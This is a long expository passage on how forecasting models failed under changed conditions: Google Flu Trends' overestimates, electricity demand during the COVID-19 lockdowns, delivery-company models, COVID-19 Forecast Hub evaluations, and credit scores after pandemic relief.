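Google replaced the model on September 24, 2009. The engineers used almost the same method, but added data from about the first five months of the pandemic and allowed less common queries. The new model had about 160 queries, only 11 of them from the original. Searches for flu symptoms rose from 8% to 69% of the model's query volume, while searches for complications and their symptoms fell from 48% to 17%.

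The new model's correlation for the first wave was 0.95, but this is weak evidence because the engineers had fitted it to data from those weeks. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the launch. Nationally, Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.98 and an estimated peak of 7.1%, compared with an actual peak of 7.7%. In New York City, the estimates peaked three weeks too early.

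Because Google's 2009 flu model performed well in the following seasons, the engineers did not refit it to newer searches. Copeland and colleagues acknowledged this in 2013, two years after Cook and colleagues wrote that Google updated its flu models every year.

### Two years of overestimates

Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) found in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the Flu Trends estimate was higher than the CDC's figure in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 21, 2011 to September 1, 2013. In the first week of 2012, the estimate was about 65% too high. The flu season was mild, so the gap was only 1.1 percentage points and attracted little attention.

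The next winter, Flu Trends greatly overestimated flu activity. According to Olson and colleagues, the official share of visits for flu-like illness peaked at 6.1% in late December 2012, while Flu Trends' estimate peaked three weeks later at 10.6%. For the week of January 13, Copeland and colleagues give an estimate of 10.56% and an official figure of 4.52%, a wider gap than the one between the two peaks. By Olson and colleagues' measure, Flu Trends also put the start of the season eight weeks too early. Google's engineers cared most about the start and the peak, and Flu Trends got both wrong.

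Olson and colleagues also compared the fit of both models in the weeks used to build them with the fit afterward.

| R² with official figures | Original model, weeks used to build it | Original model, later weeks | Revised model, weeks used to build it | Revised model, later weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.91 | 0.64 | 0.94 | 0.73 |
| Mid-Atlantic states | 0.79 | 0.27 | 0.77 | 0.57 |
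| New York | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.77 |

The fit worsened everywhere except in the revised model's estimates for New York City, which had fitted poorly from the start. The national decline looks modest because R² does not measure whether estimates are too high or too low overall. For the 2012/13 season alone, R² was 0.90, even though the estimates of excess illness were 2.7 times the actual amount.

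The errors were also predictable. An estimate that was too high one week was usually too high the next, a pattern statisticians call autocorrelation, so the model's users could have corrected the estimates with information they already had. The first three columns below come from Copeland and colleagues. The fourth subtracts the error from two weeks earlier, which the CDC's reports would have revealed by then, and the last repeats the CDC's figure from two weeks earlier.

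| Week starting | CDC | Flu Trends | Flu Trends minus its error two weeks earlier | CDC figure from two weeks earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 23, 2012 | 6.07% | 7.90% | – | – |
| December 30 | 4.65% | 8.62% | – | – |
| January 6, 2013 | 4.33% | 10.11% | 8.28% | 6.07% |
| January 13 | 4.52% | 10.56% | 6.59% | 4.65% |
| January 20 | 4.22% | 9.41% | 3.63% | 4.33% |

Subtracting the old error changed the estimate for January 20 from 5.2 points too high to 0.6 points too low. Repeating the old CDC figure was even more accurate in these weeks, partly because flu levels were no longer changing much.

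Over a longer period, the mean absolute error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends, compared with 0.311 for a model that used only the CDC's past figures and the week of the year. A model that combined both sources had an error of 0.232. Its formula was

CDCₜ = α + β₁GFTₜ + β₂CDCₜ₋₂ + β₃(GFTₜ₋₂ − CDCₜ₋₂) + β₄(GFTₜ₋₃ − CDCₜ₋₃) + γ(week),

where GFTₜ is the Flu Trends estimate for week t and γ(week) is an adjustment for the time of year. The two terms in brackets are the latest known errors. Searches therefore did contain useful information about flu, even while the published estimates were worse than old official data.

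### Why the estimates rose too high

Copeland and colleagues at Google blamed the model's error in the 2012/13 season on heavy news coverage, which they argue made healthy people search for flu. Google's engineers had known this could happen since 2008, when the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries and searches for it immediately increased. They had a filter for such spikes, but they had designed it for bursts of three to seven days, and in 2012/13 searches stayed high for the whole season.

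Lazer and colleagues doubt that news coverage was the main cause of the error. The bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the 2009 pandemic probably brought at least as much coverage, but the 2009 version of the model fitted those periods relatively well. Google's chart of news coverage against error seems to include coverage only from about 2010, which leaves out both episodes. The strongest evidence against the news explanation is that the estimates were already 65% too high in early 2012, a year before the coverage blamed for the error.

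Changes to Google's search service are another possible cause. Google constantly changes the service to give users quicker answers and to sell advertising, and it reported 86 changes in June and July 2012 alone. In June 2011, it announced that it was suggesting related searches, so someone who looked up flu might see a suggestion to search for treatments. In February 2012, it announced that it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Either change could produce more flu-related searches from the same number of patients.

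The timing fits this explanation, because the long run of overestimates began about two months after the first announcement. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, also tracked the errors closely. But this evidence is circumstantial. Outsiders did not have the list of queries and could not count how many people typed a query themselves and how many clicked on a suggestion. Google could have counted them, but its 2013 paper did not examine this explanation. Publishing the list would have attracted searches that distorted the estimates, so Google's engineers had a reason to keep it secret, but the secrecy also kept others from finding the cause.

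Olson and colleagues raise a third possibility, that the model failed when epidemics differed from those in its training data. This explains the 2009 failure well, since the virus arrived in spring, mostly affected the young and led to fewer searches about complications. It poorly explains the failure in 2012/13, when the epidemic was early and fairly severe but about as intense as the one in 2003/04, which was in the training data.

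According to Google's paper, refitting the same type of model to data from 2003 to 2012 lowered its estimate for the week of January 13 from 10.56% to 8.21%. Keeping the model up to date would therefore have removed about two-fifths of the six-point error, as one would expect if search habits had been changing for some time. The remaining 3.7 points came from something the model could not have learned from earlier seasons. News coverage is a plausible reason, but so are the diagnoses that Google began to show in February 2012, late in the last complete season available for refitting. Lasting changes in how people searched probably pushed the estimates up from 2011, and alarm in the winter of 2012/13 pushed them up further.

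In 2013 Google changed the model to reduce the influence of queries during heavy news coverage. It also adopted the elastic net, a penalized regression that gives each query its own weight. Lazer and colleagues found that the new estimates for the 2013/14 season were too high in 23 of 31 weeks and about 30% too high at the peak. Google's mean absolute error was 0.211, compared with 0.233 for the model based on the CDC's past figures and the season, and 0.085 for the two combined. With only 30 weeks of data, none of these national differences was statistically significant, but across the CDC's ten regions the combined model was clearly better than the others. Google's errors were still autocorrelated, so its model was leaving out information that would have improved the estimates.

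### Whether the searches were worth having

*Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends* (Kandula and Shaman, 2019) argues that critics judged Flu Trends by a goal it was never meant to meet. Ginsberg and colleagues had said from the beginning that it should supplement the CDC's system, not replace it. Kandula and Shaman also point out that most critics used the CDC's final figures. The CDC revises its first reports for weeks as more clinics send in data, so health officials at the time had only the first reports, which also contained errors.

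They therefore tested how well officials could have estimated flu levels by combining the two sources. Each week, their program estimated the current level of flu from the CDC's latest three weekly figures and Flu Trends' estimates for the current week and the three before it. It used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, trained only on earlier weeks. Over four seasons, the mean squared error fell by 44%, from 0.382 to 0.215. A forecast from the CDC's figures alone had an error of 0.301, so adding the Flu Trends data improved the estimate.

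The four seasons exclude 2012/13. In that season, the correction cut Flu Trends' error by 89%, from 5.75 to 0.62 (the paper's abstract gives 80%). But the forecast from the CDC's figures alone had an error of only 0.43, so officials would have estimated the current week more accurately by ignoring Flu Trends than by correcting it.

Kandula and Shaman also say that the corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's own first reports, but their figures do not seem to support this. Over the same four seasons, the first reports had a mean squared error of roughly 0.14, lower than the corrected estimates' 0.215. The search data were, however, available about a week sooner, which also helped with forecasting. Adding the corrected estimates to a standard forecasting model reduced its errors over the next one to four weeks by about a fifth.

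*Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* (2014) supports combining data sources. In a model repeatedly refitted to recent data, adding Flu Trends to past flu levels lowered the error on new weeks by 16% to 53%, depending on how much history the model used.

### Repeating last week's number

Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Flu Trends with one of the simplest possible baselines, a recency rule that predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal last week's. The rule has no parameters to fit and uses no search data. From March 2007 to August 2015, its mean absolute error was 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Flu Trends. The rule was also more accurate when they replaced the CDC's final figures with its first reports, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.42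 for Flu Trends.

Part of the reason is that the rule recovers immediately from a change it did not predict. Castle explains this with a series whose average suddenly moves from μ to μ*. A model fitted to the old average will be wrong by about μ* − μ every week until someone refits it. The recency rule makes that error only once, because the next week it starts from the new level. However, its predictions have more random error, because each one includes the previous week's random fluctuations.

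Castle thinks the rule succeeded because it was adaptable, not because it was simple, and that a complex model could be adaptable too. She also points out that the rule cannot predict exponential growth. If the share of visits doubles every week, repeating last week's number gives half the true value. This is a serious limitation in a system meant to give early warning of an epidemic, but it barely shows in the average error because most weeks have no such growth. Katsikopoulos and colleagues responded to the commentaries with a second rule, which they call trend-recency.

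The recency rule is therefore more useful as a benchmark for Flu Trends than as a replacement for it. Flu Trends analyzed billions of searches, so it should at least have been more accurate than using last week's number as the forecast. Its correlation of 0.97 could not show whether it was.

### The end of the service and its successors

Google revised the model once more in August 2014, and Kandula and Shaman found that the final version was not much better than its predecessors. The company stopped publishing estimates in August 2015 without giving a reason. It kept the old estimates online and gave researchers access to search data to build their own models.

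Later systems combine search data with recent official figures and continually refit their models. *Improved Real-Time Influenza Surveillance* (2019) describes how researchers extended one of them, ARGO (autoregression with Google search information), from the United States to eight Latin American countries. Every week, ARGO recalculates the weight of each search term from the latest two years of data, while also accounting for recent flu levels and the season. The official figures limit the effect of a surge in searches caused by news coverage, and the weights adjust if people's search habits change permanently. Kandula and Shaman report that their own search-based estimates had no large errors in the severe 2017/18 season or the long one that followed.

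The covid-19 pandemic made it harder to estimate flu levels from searches. An undated essay, *Bring back Google Flu Trends*, argues for reviving public search-based surveillance but acknowledges that the pandemic changed how people search for infectious diseases. In the spring of 2020, searches for "flu" soared while flu itself was at a normal level for the season. A frequently refitted model can adapt to such a change only after some of the new search data and the matching flu figures are available.

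### Which warnings came before the failures

In their 2009 paper, Ginsberg and colleagues warned that panic among healthy people or a drug recall could cause a surge in searches and "exaggerated estimates". The warning was published almost four years before the winter of 2012/13 and described one likely cause of that winter's error. It did not cover the first failure, when the estimates were too low.

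The lack of a pandemic in the training data was a better warning of the first failure. Google had no search data from before 2003, and no flu pandemic had occurred for about forty years, so nobody could test the model on one. Cook and colleagues later made the same point. The 2009 paper also showed that flu complications were the largest topic among the 45 queries, with more than a third of the search volume. That was a reason to ask how the model would perform if a new virus caused a different pattern of illness, although nobody could have known that one would arrive within months.

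In 2010, the year before the long run of errors began, Goel and colleagues found that Flu Trends was not much more accurate than a simple projection from two-week-old CDC figures. This showed that users would lose little by relying on the official data, and that Google should have been reporting its accuracy against such a projection. The finding did not indicate that the estimates would become too high.

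The autocorrelated errors were the most specific sign of the second failure. By the spring of 2012, anyone who downloaded the two public series could see that Flu Trends had been too high in nearly every week since the previous August. An alarm rule on weekly errors could be designed to catch this pattern. Google's engineers reviewed the model after each season, but their 2013 account measured its errors in percentage points, so an estimate that was 65% too high in a mild winter appeared as a gap of 1.13 points.

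## Demand and epidemic forecasts during the pandemic

Google's engineers had whole flu seasons to notice that Flu Trends was drifting. But when governments closed workplaces and told people to stay at home in March 2020, many forecasting models with good records became badly wrong within days. Most of these models predicted demand from recent figures (lagged values) and calendar patterns such as the day of the week, so they were accurate only while people kept to their routines.

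Giving a model up-to-date figures for past demand does not solve the problem, because a lockdown can change how past demand relates to future demand, which is called concept shift. Suppose a country normally uses 50 gigawatts of electricity on a Sunday evening and 60 on a Monday evening, so its model learns to multiply Sunday's figure by 1.2 to forecast Monday's. In a lockdown, with offices closed, demand is 50 on both days. The model receives the correct figure for Sunday but still forecasts 60 for Monday, and it repeats the mistake every week until someone changes the multiplier.

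### Repeating last week's growth

In an epidemic, the trend keeps changing. The simplest trend model forecasts the next figure by multiplying the latest figure, yₜ, by the latest growth factor, gₜ = yₜ / yₜ₋₁. The table shows forecasts for an invented epidemic from this model and from the recency rule that did well against Flu Trends.

| Week | Actual cases | Forecast repeating last week's growth | Forecast repeating last week's number |
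|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | – | – |
| 2 | 200 | – | 100 |
| 3 | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | 600 | 800 | 400 |
| 5 | 600 | 900 | 600 |
| 6 | 400 | 600 | 600 |
| 7 | 200 | 267 | 400 |
| 8 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

The growth model is exactly right in weeks 3 and 8, when cases are steadily doubling or halving, and 33% to 50% too high in the four weeks between. The forecast divided by the outcome equals gₜ / gₜ₊₁, so the error depends on how much the growth factor changes, not on how fast cases are rising. A long record from weeks of steady growth therefore gives no information about the error at the peak. Errors also multiply as the model forecasts further ahead. In week 3, its forecast for week 7 would be 400 × 2⁴ = 6,400 cases, 32 times the actual number.

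### Electricity demand in the lockdowns

Électricité de France (EDF), the main French electricity supplier, forecasts demand with generalized additive models, which add up a smooth curve for each input. Three EDF researchers, Obst, de Vilmarest and Goude (2020), tested such a model on public data in *Adaptive Methods for Short-Term Electricity Load Forecasting During COVID-19 Lockdown in France*. They fitted it to data from 2012 to August 2019. The inputs were the type of day, the time of year, the temperature, and demand one day and one week earlier.

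From September 2019 to mid-March 2020, the model's average error was 1.39% of demand. In the first month of the lockdown it was 4.83%, and the forecasts were persistently too high. Every day's demand had started to look like a Saturday's, while the model still forecast the usual jump on Mondays.

Grid operators had similar trouble. *Using Mobility for Electrical Load Forecasting During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Chen, Yang and Zhang, 2020) compares published day-ahead forecasts from April 2019 and April 2020. California's were 1.28% too high in 2019 and 5.39% too high in 2020, although by then people had been at home for a month and the operator had made manual corrections. The paper describes Germany's errors as larger too, but by its own figures the German forecasts went from 3.51% too low to 2.49% too high, a slightly smaller error in the opposite direction. Only California's figures therefore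 show a clear loss of accuracy.

When a forecast is too high, operators schedule more generation than they need, which costs money but is less dangerous than a shortage. California ISO (2020), the state's grid operator, reported in *COVID-19 Impacts to California ISO Load & Markets* that the stay-at-home order had not affected grid reliability as of late July.

### Correcting the French model with a Kalman filter

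Obst and colleagues kept the curves the model had learned and let only their weights change. If f(xₜ) is the list of the model's effects on day t (one for temperature, one for the time of year and so on) and θₜ is the list of weights, the forecast is the weighted sum θₜᵀf(xₜ). A Kalman filter revises the weights after each new observation yₜ:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + Kₜ (yₜ − θₜᵀf(xₜ)), where Kₜ = Pₜ f(xₜ) / (f(xₜ)ᵀ Pₜ f(xₜ) + σ²).

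Pₜ measures the uncertainty about the weights, and σ² measures the ordinary noise in demand. The smaller Pₜ is, the more the filter attributes a forecast error to noise and the less it changes the weights. Each observation reduces Pₜ, and before the next one the filter adds Q to account for how much the weights may have drifted.

For example, suppose a single weight multiplies the whole forecast. The weight starts at 1, the forecast is 60 gigawatts, actual demand is 51, and σ² is 1. If the weight is uncertain by about 1% (P = 0.0001), the filter lowers it to 0.96, and the next forecast for a similar day is 57.6. If the weight is uncertain by about 10% (P = 0.01), the filter lowers it to 0.854, and the next forecast is 51.2. The second filter has almost fully adjusted after one observation, but in normal times it would adjust just as much to random fluctuations.

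By March 2020, years of stable data had made the estimated uncertainty in the weights very small. Obst and colleagues therefore marked a break in the data by setting Q very high on March 16, which they treated as the start of the lockdown. The table shows average percentage errors.

| Method | September 1 to March 15 | March 16 to April 15 | April 16 to June 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
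| Kalman filter, no break | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with break | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
| Changes copied from Italy | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted combination of methods | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

With information about the break, which newspapers had widely reported, the filter cut the standard model's error by 43% in the first month and by 48% in the following weeks, when accuracy was almost back to normal. Without that information, it cut the error by only 24% in the first month.

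A filter cannot correct forecasts until it has data from the first unusual day. For the first two days, the team reduced the root mean squared error from 3,005 to 1,984 megawatts by copying the changes in Italy, whose lockdown had begun a week earlier. By May, Italian demand was recovering faster than French demand, and the copied changes made the forecasts worse than the standard model's. Forecasts that treated every day as a Saturday were also poor, but they were too low while the others were too high, so including them improved the combined forecast in the first month.

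These errors are probably smaller than a supplier would have made at the time, because the team used actual temperatures instead of weather forecasts. The approach later won a competition for day-ahead forecasts in unstable periods. In *State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition*, de Vilmarest and Goude (2021) argue that it combines the strengths of two kinds of model: those based only on past demand, which adapt quickly but ignore the weather, and those that learn complicated effects from history but cannot adapt. They acknowledge refining their method by trial and error during the competition, so the published results may overstate its accuracy. *Human spatial dynamics for electricity demand forecasting* (2023) applies the same kind of filter to France's 2022 energy crisis.

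Another remedy was to add an input that directly measures the change in behavior. Chen and colleagues used phone data from Apple and Google on how much people were moving around. *Open-Access Data and Toolbox for Tracking COVID-19 Impact on Power Systems* (2021) found that, in every test, such mobility data improved forecasts more than electricity prices or covid-19 case counts did. But the public mobility data covered only part of 2020, so nobody could have used them to prepare a model before the first lockdown.

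### Grocery and restaurant deliveries

There is much less evidence from retail, and it comes mostly from the companies themselves. Instacart, an American service whose workers shop for customers in ordinary stores, uses a model to predict whether a store will have each item. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reports that the company's accuracy measure for these predictions fell from 93% to 61% starting in mid-March, as customers stockpiled toilet paper, wipes and eggs. Instacart began training the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three. By June the measure had recovered to about 85%.

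The article does not define the measure exactly. Instacart's later account, *How Instacart's Item Availability Evolved Over the Pandemic*, confirms that the model adapted too slowly and that cancellations due to missing items jumped, but gives no accuracy figures. It describes a stopgap that needs no retraining, in which Instacart raises or lowers the probability threshold for offering an item in the app. A higher threshold hides some items that are in stock, but customers who order are more likely to get what they chose. In a follow-up post, Instacart adds that its catalog grew several times larger during the pandemic, so shoppers had rarely reported on most items.

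The meal-delivery company DoorDash made the opposite error from the electricity companies. *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19* (Cai, 2020) explains that DoorDash's demand model had learned that people eat out more from March to May. When restaurants closed their dining rooms, the model severely underpredicted orders, although it later partly recovered. In a three-week test, a retrained model's forecasts were within the company's target range of demand percentiles 95% of the time, compared with 67% for the old model.

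That improvement does not measure how much the pandemic had worsened the forecasts, because DoorDash also changed the model's target, settings and inputs. Unlike Instacart, DoorDash got better results by training on older data, using a full year that included the months before the pandemic instead of the previous eight weeks. Reducing the share of pre-pandemic data did not help. This may be because the model's inputs already included recent demand, so it could adjust to the new level while learning holiday and weekly patterns from the longer history.

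Neither company published its data or compared its model with a simple baseline. These accounts contain only anecdotes about empty shelves and no error figures, from before or after the pandemic began, for forecasts of toilet paper or flour sales.

### The COVID-19 Forecast Hub

Forecasts of covid-19 itself were far better documented. In April 2020 the CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst set up the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week before anyone knew the outcomes. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. The Hub also combined the submissions into a single forecast, the ensemble, which the CDC published.

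The teams submitted prediction intervals as well as single numbers. A 95% interval should contain the eventual figure 95% of the time, and the share that actually do is called its coverage. To compare models, evaluators used the weighted interval score, which combines the error of the central estimate with a penalty for each interval. For an interval from l to u that should contain the outcome with probability 1 − α, the penalty before weighting is

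(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from the outcome to the interval, if it falls outside).

For a 95% interval, 2/α is 40, so each death outside the interval adds 40 to the penalty. A narrow interval therefore scores better overall only if it usually contains the outcome. Suppose a model's interval for weekly deaths is 900 to 1,100 and a cautious baseline's is 500 to 1,500. If 1,050 people die, the penalty is 200 for the model and 1,000 for the baseline. If 1,400 die, the model's penalty rises to 12,200 and the baseline's stays at 1,000.

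*Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 models of weekly deaths from April 2020 to October 2021, including the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble and baseline. The baseline used last week's number as its central estimate and based its intervals on past week-to-week changes. Eighteen models scored better than the baseline, and the ensemble scored 39% better. The ensemble's 95% intervals contained the reported number of deaths 90% of the time. For half of the 28 models, that figure was below 80%, and the lowest was 31%.

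The averages don't show how the models performed when the trend changed. Cramer and colleagues examined four waves in selected states, ending with the Delta wave in summer 2021. The models generally predicted too few deaths while deaths were rising and too many while they were falling, as the growth model does at a peak. In the waves examined in Florida and North Dakota, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. In those in Louisiana and Michigan, the intervals contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

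Case forecasts did worse. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez et al., 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts from 26 models between July 2020 and December 2021. At the state level, only seven of 22 models beat the baseline. Some teams' 95% intervals contained the actual case count as little as 23% of the time, and coverage dropped below 50% as cases rose in the winter of 2020 and in the Delta and Omicron waves. In the last ensemble forecasts the CDC posted, in December 2021, case numbers fell outside the 95% interval in most places, even one week ahead.

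The baseline, which always predicts no change, beat most models while cases were rising or falling, because its prediction intervals were wider. Only one model, LNQ-ens1, had coverage of at least 90% at the national, state and county levels. Its team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, so its record doesn't include the Delta or Omicron waves.

Deaths are easier to forecast than cases because reported cases rise first, and nearly all the death models used case counts. Cases have no established early signal. This makes the death forecasts' better record less useful, since a health department would prefer to know about a wave before the infections that lead to the deaths.

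Forecasts of hospital admissions have had mixed results. *Improving Outbreak Forecasts Through Model Augmentation* (2025) gives average interval scores, where lower is better, for real-time forecasts. For covid-19 admissions, the ensemble scored 14.6 and a naive forecast 24.8, an improvement of 41%. For influenza, the scores were 19.6 and 22.3, an improvement of 12%, and one model that fitted a smooth curve to the data scored 30, worse than the naive forecast.

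Officials most need forecasts at turning points, so an average over quiet weeks is arguably the wrong test. Cramer and colleagues agree that turning points deserve separate study, but warn against scoring models on them alone. A model that predicts a dramatic change every week would score very well on such a test, despite raising false alarms the rest of the time.

### What forecasters could have known

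Anyone who read the list of inputs to the standard electricity forecasting models could see that they would register closed offices only after demand had changed. No forecaster could have known the date of the first lockdown from their data, and California ISO fairly said that its models "could not have anticipated the stay-at-home order". Chen and colleagues point out that nothing comparable had happened since the modern grid was built, so the models had never been tested on such an event, despite years of good results. Operators could still have prepared a way to adapt quickly without knowing what they would need it for. Methods were available, since the Kalman filter dates from 1960 and Harvey and Koopman published a study of adaptive electricity forecasts in 1993.

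In November 2020, the Hub's routine evaluation of its epidemic forecasts showed that fewer than half of the outcomes in states and territories fell inside the ensemble's 95% intervals for cases one week ahead. This was a specific warning of what would go wrong with Delta and Omicron, and the CDC had it 13 months before it stopped posting case forecasts. The evidence was a stronger reason to widen the intervals or attach a warning whenever cases were rising fast than to drop the forecasts altogether, since the ensemble still beat the baseline on average.

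The Hub had asked for forecasts that allowed for every way policy and behavior might change, but according to the teams' descriptions, only seven of the 28 death models and three of the 26 case models explicitly assumed that behavior would change during the forecast period. People who saw a model only in a journal often had less information for judging it. Lopez and colleagues cite a review in which half of the published covid-19 models gave no probabilities and about a quarter included no evaluation of their accuracy.

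New variants may be easier to anticipate than lockdowns, because laboratories can detect a variant while it is still a small share of cases. *Incorporating variant frequencies data into short-term forecasting for COVID-19 cases and deaths* presents a neural network whose many inputs include variants' shares of cases. Its developers report that it was consistently more accurate than the CDC's ensemble over a year of weekly forecasts, especially three and four weeks ahead.

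## Credit models during and after the pandemic

Electricity forecasters could see their errors the day after a lockdown began, but lenders had to wait much longer because a borrower may take two years to default. Governments supported incomes and let people postpone payments, so defaults fell even as unemployment rose sharply. This unusual combination made the models that predict banks' losses less reliable, and it distorted the records that lenders would use to judge borrowers for years afterward.

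### From credit history to points

A credit score estimates the odds that a borrower will repay, based on their credit history. The Equifax Risk Score, for example, predicts how likely someone is to fall at least 90 days behind on a debt within 24 months (Kowalik, Liu and Wang, 2021, *Credit Scores Since the COVID-19 Outbreak*). The usual inputs include payment history, amounts owed, length of credit history, and utilization, the share of card limits in use.

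A typical model is a logistic regression. The scoring company converts the log-odds it produces to points:

score = A + B × ln(odds of repaying).

Suppose a score of 600 means odds of 10 to 1, with ten people repaying for each one who defaults, and every 40 extra points double the odds. Then B is 40 / ln 2, or about 57.7, and A is about 467. The table applies this invented scale to a lender with 1,000 borrowers at each of four scores. The last column shows a bad year in which everyone's odds of repaying are half what the lender expected.

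| Score | Expected odds | Expected defaults | Defaults if the odds halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 10 to 1 | 91 | 167 |
| 640 | 20 to 1 | 48 | 91 |
| 680 | 40 to 1 | 24 | 48 |
| 720 | 80 to 1 | 12 | 24 |
| All | – | 175 | 330 |

People with lower scores still default more often, and the AUC is 0.69 in both years. But borrowers at every score now default as often as those scoring 40 points lower used to, so a lender that set its interest rates and reserves for 175 defaults now has 330.

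A credit score by itself only ranks borrowers by risk. Each lender uses its past loans to estimate the default rate for each score. It then checks the calibration of those rates by comparing predicted defaults with actual ones, as *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes. Lenders also check whether new applicants resemble earlier ones, using measures such as the population stability index.

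### Unemployment without the usual losses

US unemployment reached 14.8% in April 2020. The CARES Act, a relief law Congress passed in March, let homeowners with federally backed mortgages pause their payments for up to a year (forbearance) and automatically paused payments on most federal student loans. The government also sent people money and raised unemployment benefits, and many private lenders offered relief.

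Most large American banks had just adopted an accounting rule called CECL (current expected credit losses). It requires a bank to set aside an allowance for the losses it expects over a loan's life, based partly on an economic forecast. Under the old rule, banks set money aside only once a loss was probable. *New Accounting Framework Faces Its First Test* (Loudis, Pechenik and colleagues, 2021) compares banks under the two rules. All changes in the table are percentages of the allowances at the end of 2019.

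| Period | Banks under the new rule | Banks under the old rule |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption of the rule, January 1, 2020 | +37% | – |
| First half of 2020 | +76% | +32% |
| July 2020 to June 2021 | −49% | −1% |

Banks under the new rule raised their allowances for home loans by 82% of the 2019 level in the first half of 2020 and then cut them by 72%. Across all insured US banks, the yearly charge for expected losses fell by $163.3 billion, or 123.4%, from 2020 to 2021, according to the FDIC's *Quarterly Banking Profile Fourth Quarter 2021*. By those figures, the charge went from about $132 billion to about minus $31 billion, so banks added money back to their profits in 2021.

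Large allowances in June 2020 were not necessarily a mistake, since the aid could have ended early. But banks' models had also stopped working well. Canals-Cerdá (2026) reports in *Model Risk Under CECL* that banks resorted to adjusting their loss estimates by judgment. Write-offs of uncollectible loans were already at record lows and fell further, and the gap between allowances and write-offs was wider than ever before.

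A model fitted to earlier recessions predicts more defaults when unemployment rises. In 2020 a worse outlook also brought more government aid, on a scale absent from the past data. Even a perfect forecast of unemployment would therefore have produced a poor forecast of losses. Canals-Cerdá tested this kind of model on more than 20 years of car loans, using machine learning to sort them into groups of similar risk. Accuracy worsened significantly in periods of crisis. It improved significantly once he refitted the models to data that included some of the new conditions, much as the French electricity forecasts had recovered.

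Evidence from other countries is less detailed. The Bank of England's *How has Covid affected the performance of machine learning models* (2021) describes an August 2020 survey of 26 banks that held about 88% of UK bank assets. About 35% of the banks said the pandemic had harmed the performance of their machine learning models. In the longer *The impact of Covid on machine learning and data science*, Bholat, Gharbawi and Thew (2020) suggest that large movements in unemployment and mortgage forbearance caused the problem and forced banks to recalibrate traditional models too.

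The survey did not measure how much accuracy the models lost. Banks were also using machine learning for customer service and to combat financial crime, so the 35% does not refer to credit models alone. August 2020 was too early to know how loans made during the pandemic would turn out.

*A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) examined Brazilian data from the credit bureau Experian. From February 2020, changes in the default rate and in its relation to the inputs accounted for a larger share of the total shift. The researchers suspect that relief from banks and credit bureaus caused this, but they did not test it.

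### What the credit files recorded

The CARES Act also changed what lenders told the credit bureaus. If a borrower was up to date when relief began, the lender had to report the account as current, even if the borrower then paid nothing. An account that was already behind was supposed to stay delinquent until the borrower caught up, according to *CARES Act Imposes New Rules for Credit Reporting Under FCRA*, a summary by the law firm Hunton. About 8% of borrowers were behind on their mortgages when they entered forbearance, but lenders afterward reported the vast majority of them as current, according to Insurance Journal's *Fed Warns Credit Scores ‘May Lose Some Power’ After Covid* (2021).

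For these accounts, a legal rule determined the "current" status, so it gave no information about whether the borrower could pay. Models that used payment history received it in the same format as before, but its meaning had changed.

Credit scores rose along with unemployment early in the pandemic. Kowalik and colleagues found that the average household score, which had been flat at around 712, rose by seven points between March and September 2020. Scores at the 5th percentile rose by 16 points, but those at the 75th rose by only three. After the 2008 financial crisis, scores had taken three years to rise by as much.

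Researchers within the Federal Reserve disagreed about why credit scores rose in 2020. Goodman, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Developments in the Credit Score Distribution over 2020*, attributed the rise largely to forbearance. Kowalik and colleagues attributed it mainly to lower card balances, since people were receiving aid and had fewer ways to spend it. In their data, a 10-percentage-point drop in utilization was associated with a nine-point rise in score. Changes in utilization accounted for about 30% of the rise among the lowest-scoring tenth of households and 40% to 45% among the others. They argued that too few households were in forbearance to raise the average score much.

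Kowalik and colleagues make the stronger statistical case, but they studied mortgage forbearance and left student loans out of their comparison of loan types, even though the student loan pause was automatic. Surane reports in *Fed: Almighty credit score isn't as reliable POST-COVID* that a Fed analysis found average score increases of 14 points for homeowners in mortgage forbearance and seven points for those who did not take it. Relief clearly helped those who received it, but the rise among other homeowners shows that forbearance was not the only cause.

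The two explanations have different implications for a lender. Someone who pays down a card owes less, at least until the aid runs out, whereas a lender learns nothing about a borrower's finances from a paused loan marked as current. But in both cases the score reflected conditions that were unlikely to last.

### Loans from 2021 onward

Loans opened in mid-2021 performed worse than their scores implied. Fox Business' *Loan delinquencies could be early sign of economic trouble*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that credit cards and personal loans had delinquency rates typical of scores 25 points lower. For car loans, the difference was 10 points. On the invented scale above, a 25-point gap would raise the odds of default by about 54%, and a 10-point gap would raise them by about 19%.

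The timing fits the idea that inflated scores helped cause the rise in card delinquencies. In *The Role of Credit Scores*, Sánchez and Mori (2023) found that unusually many people's scores rose to 600 or higher between the second quarter of 2020 and the fourth quarter of 2021. Delinquencies began to rise at the end of 2021. But aid was ending and prices were rising in the same period, so the timing alone cannot show how much the scores contributed.

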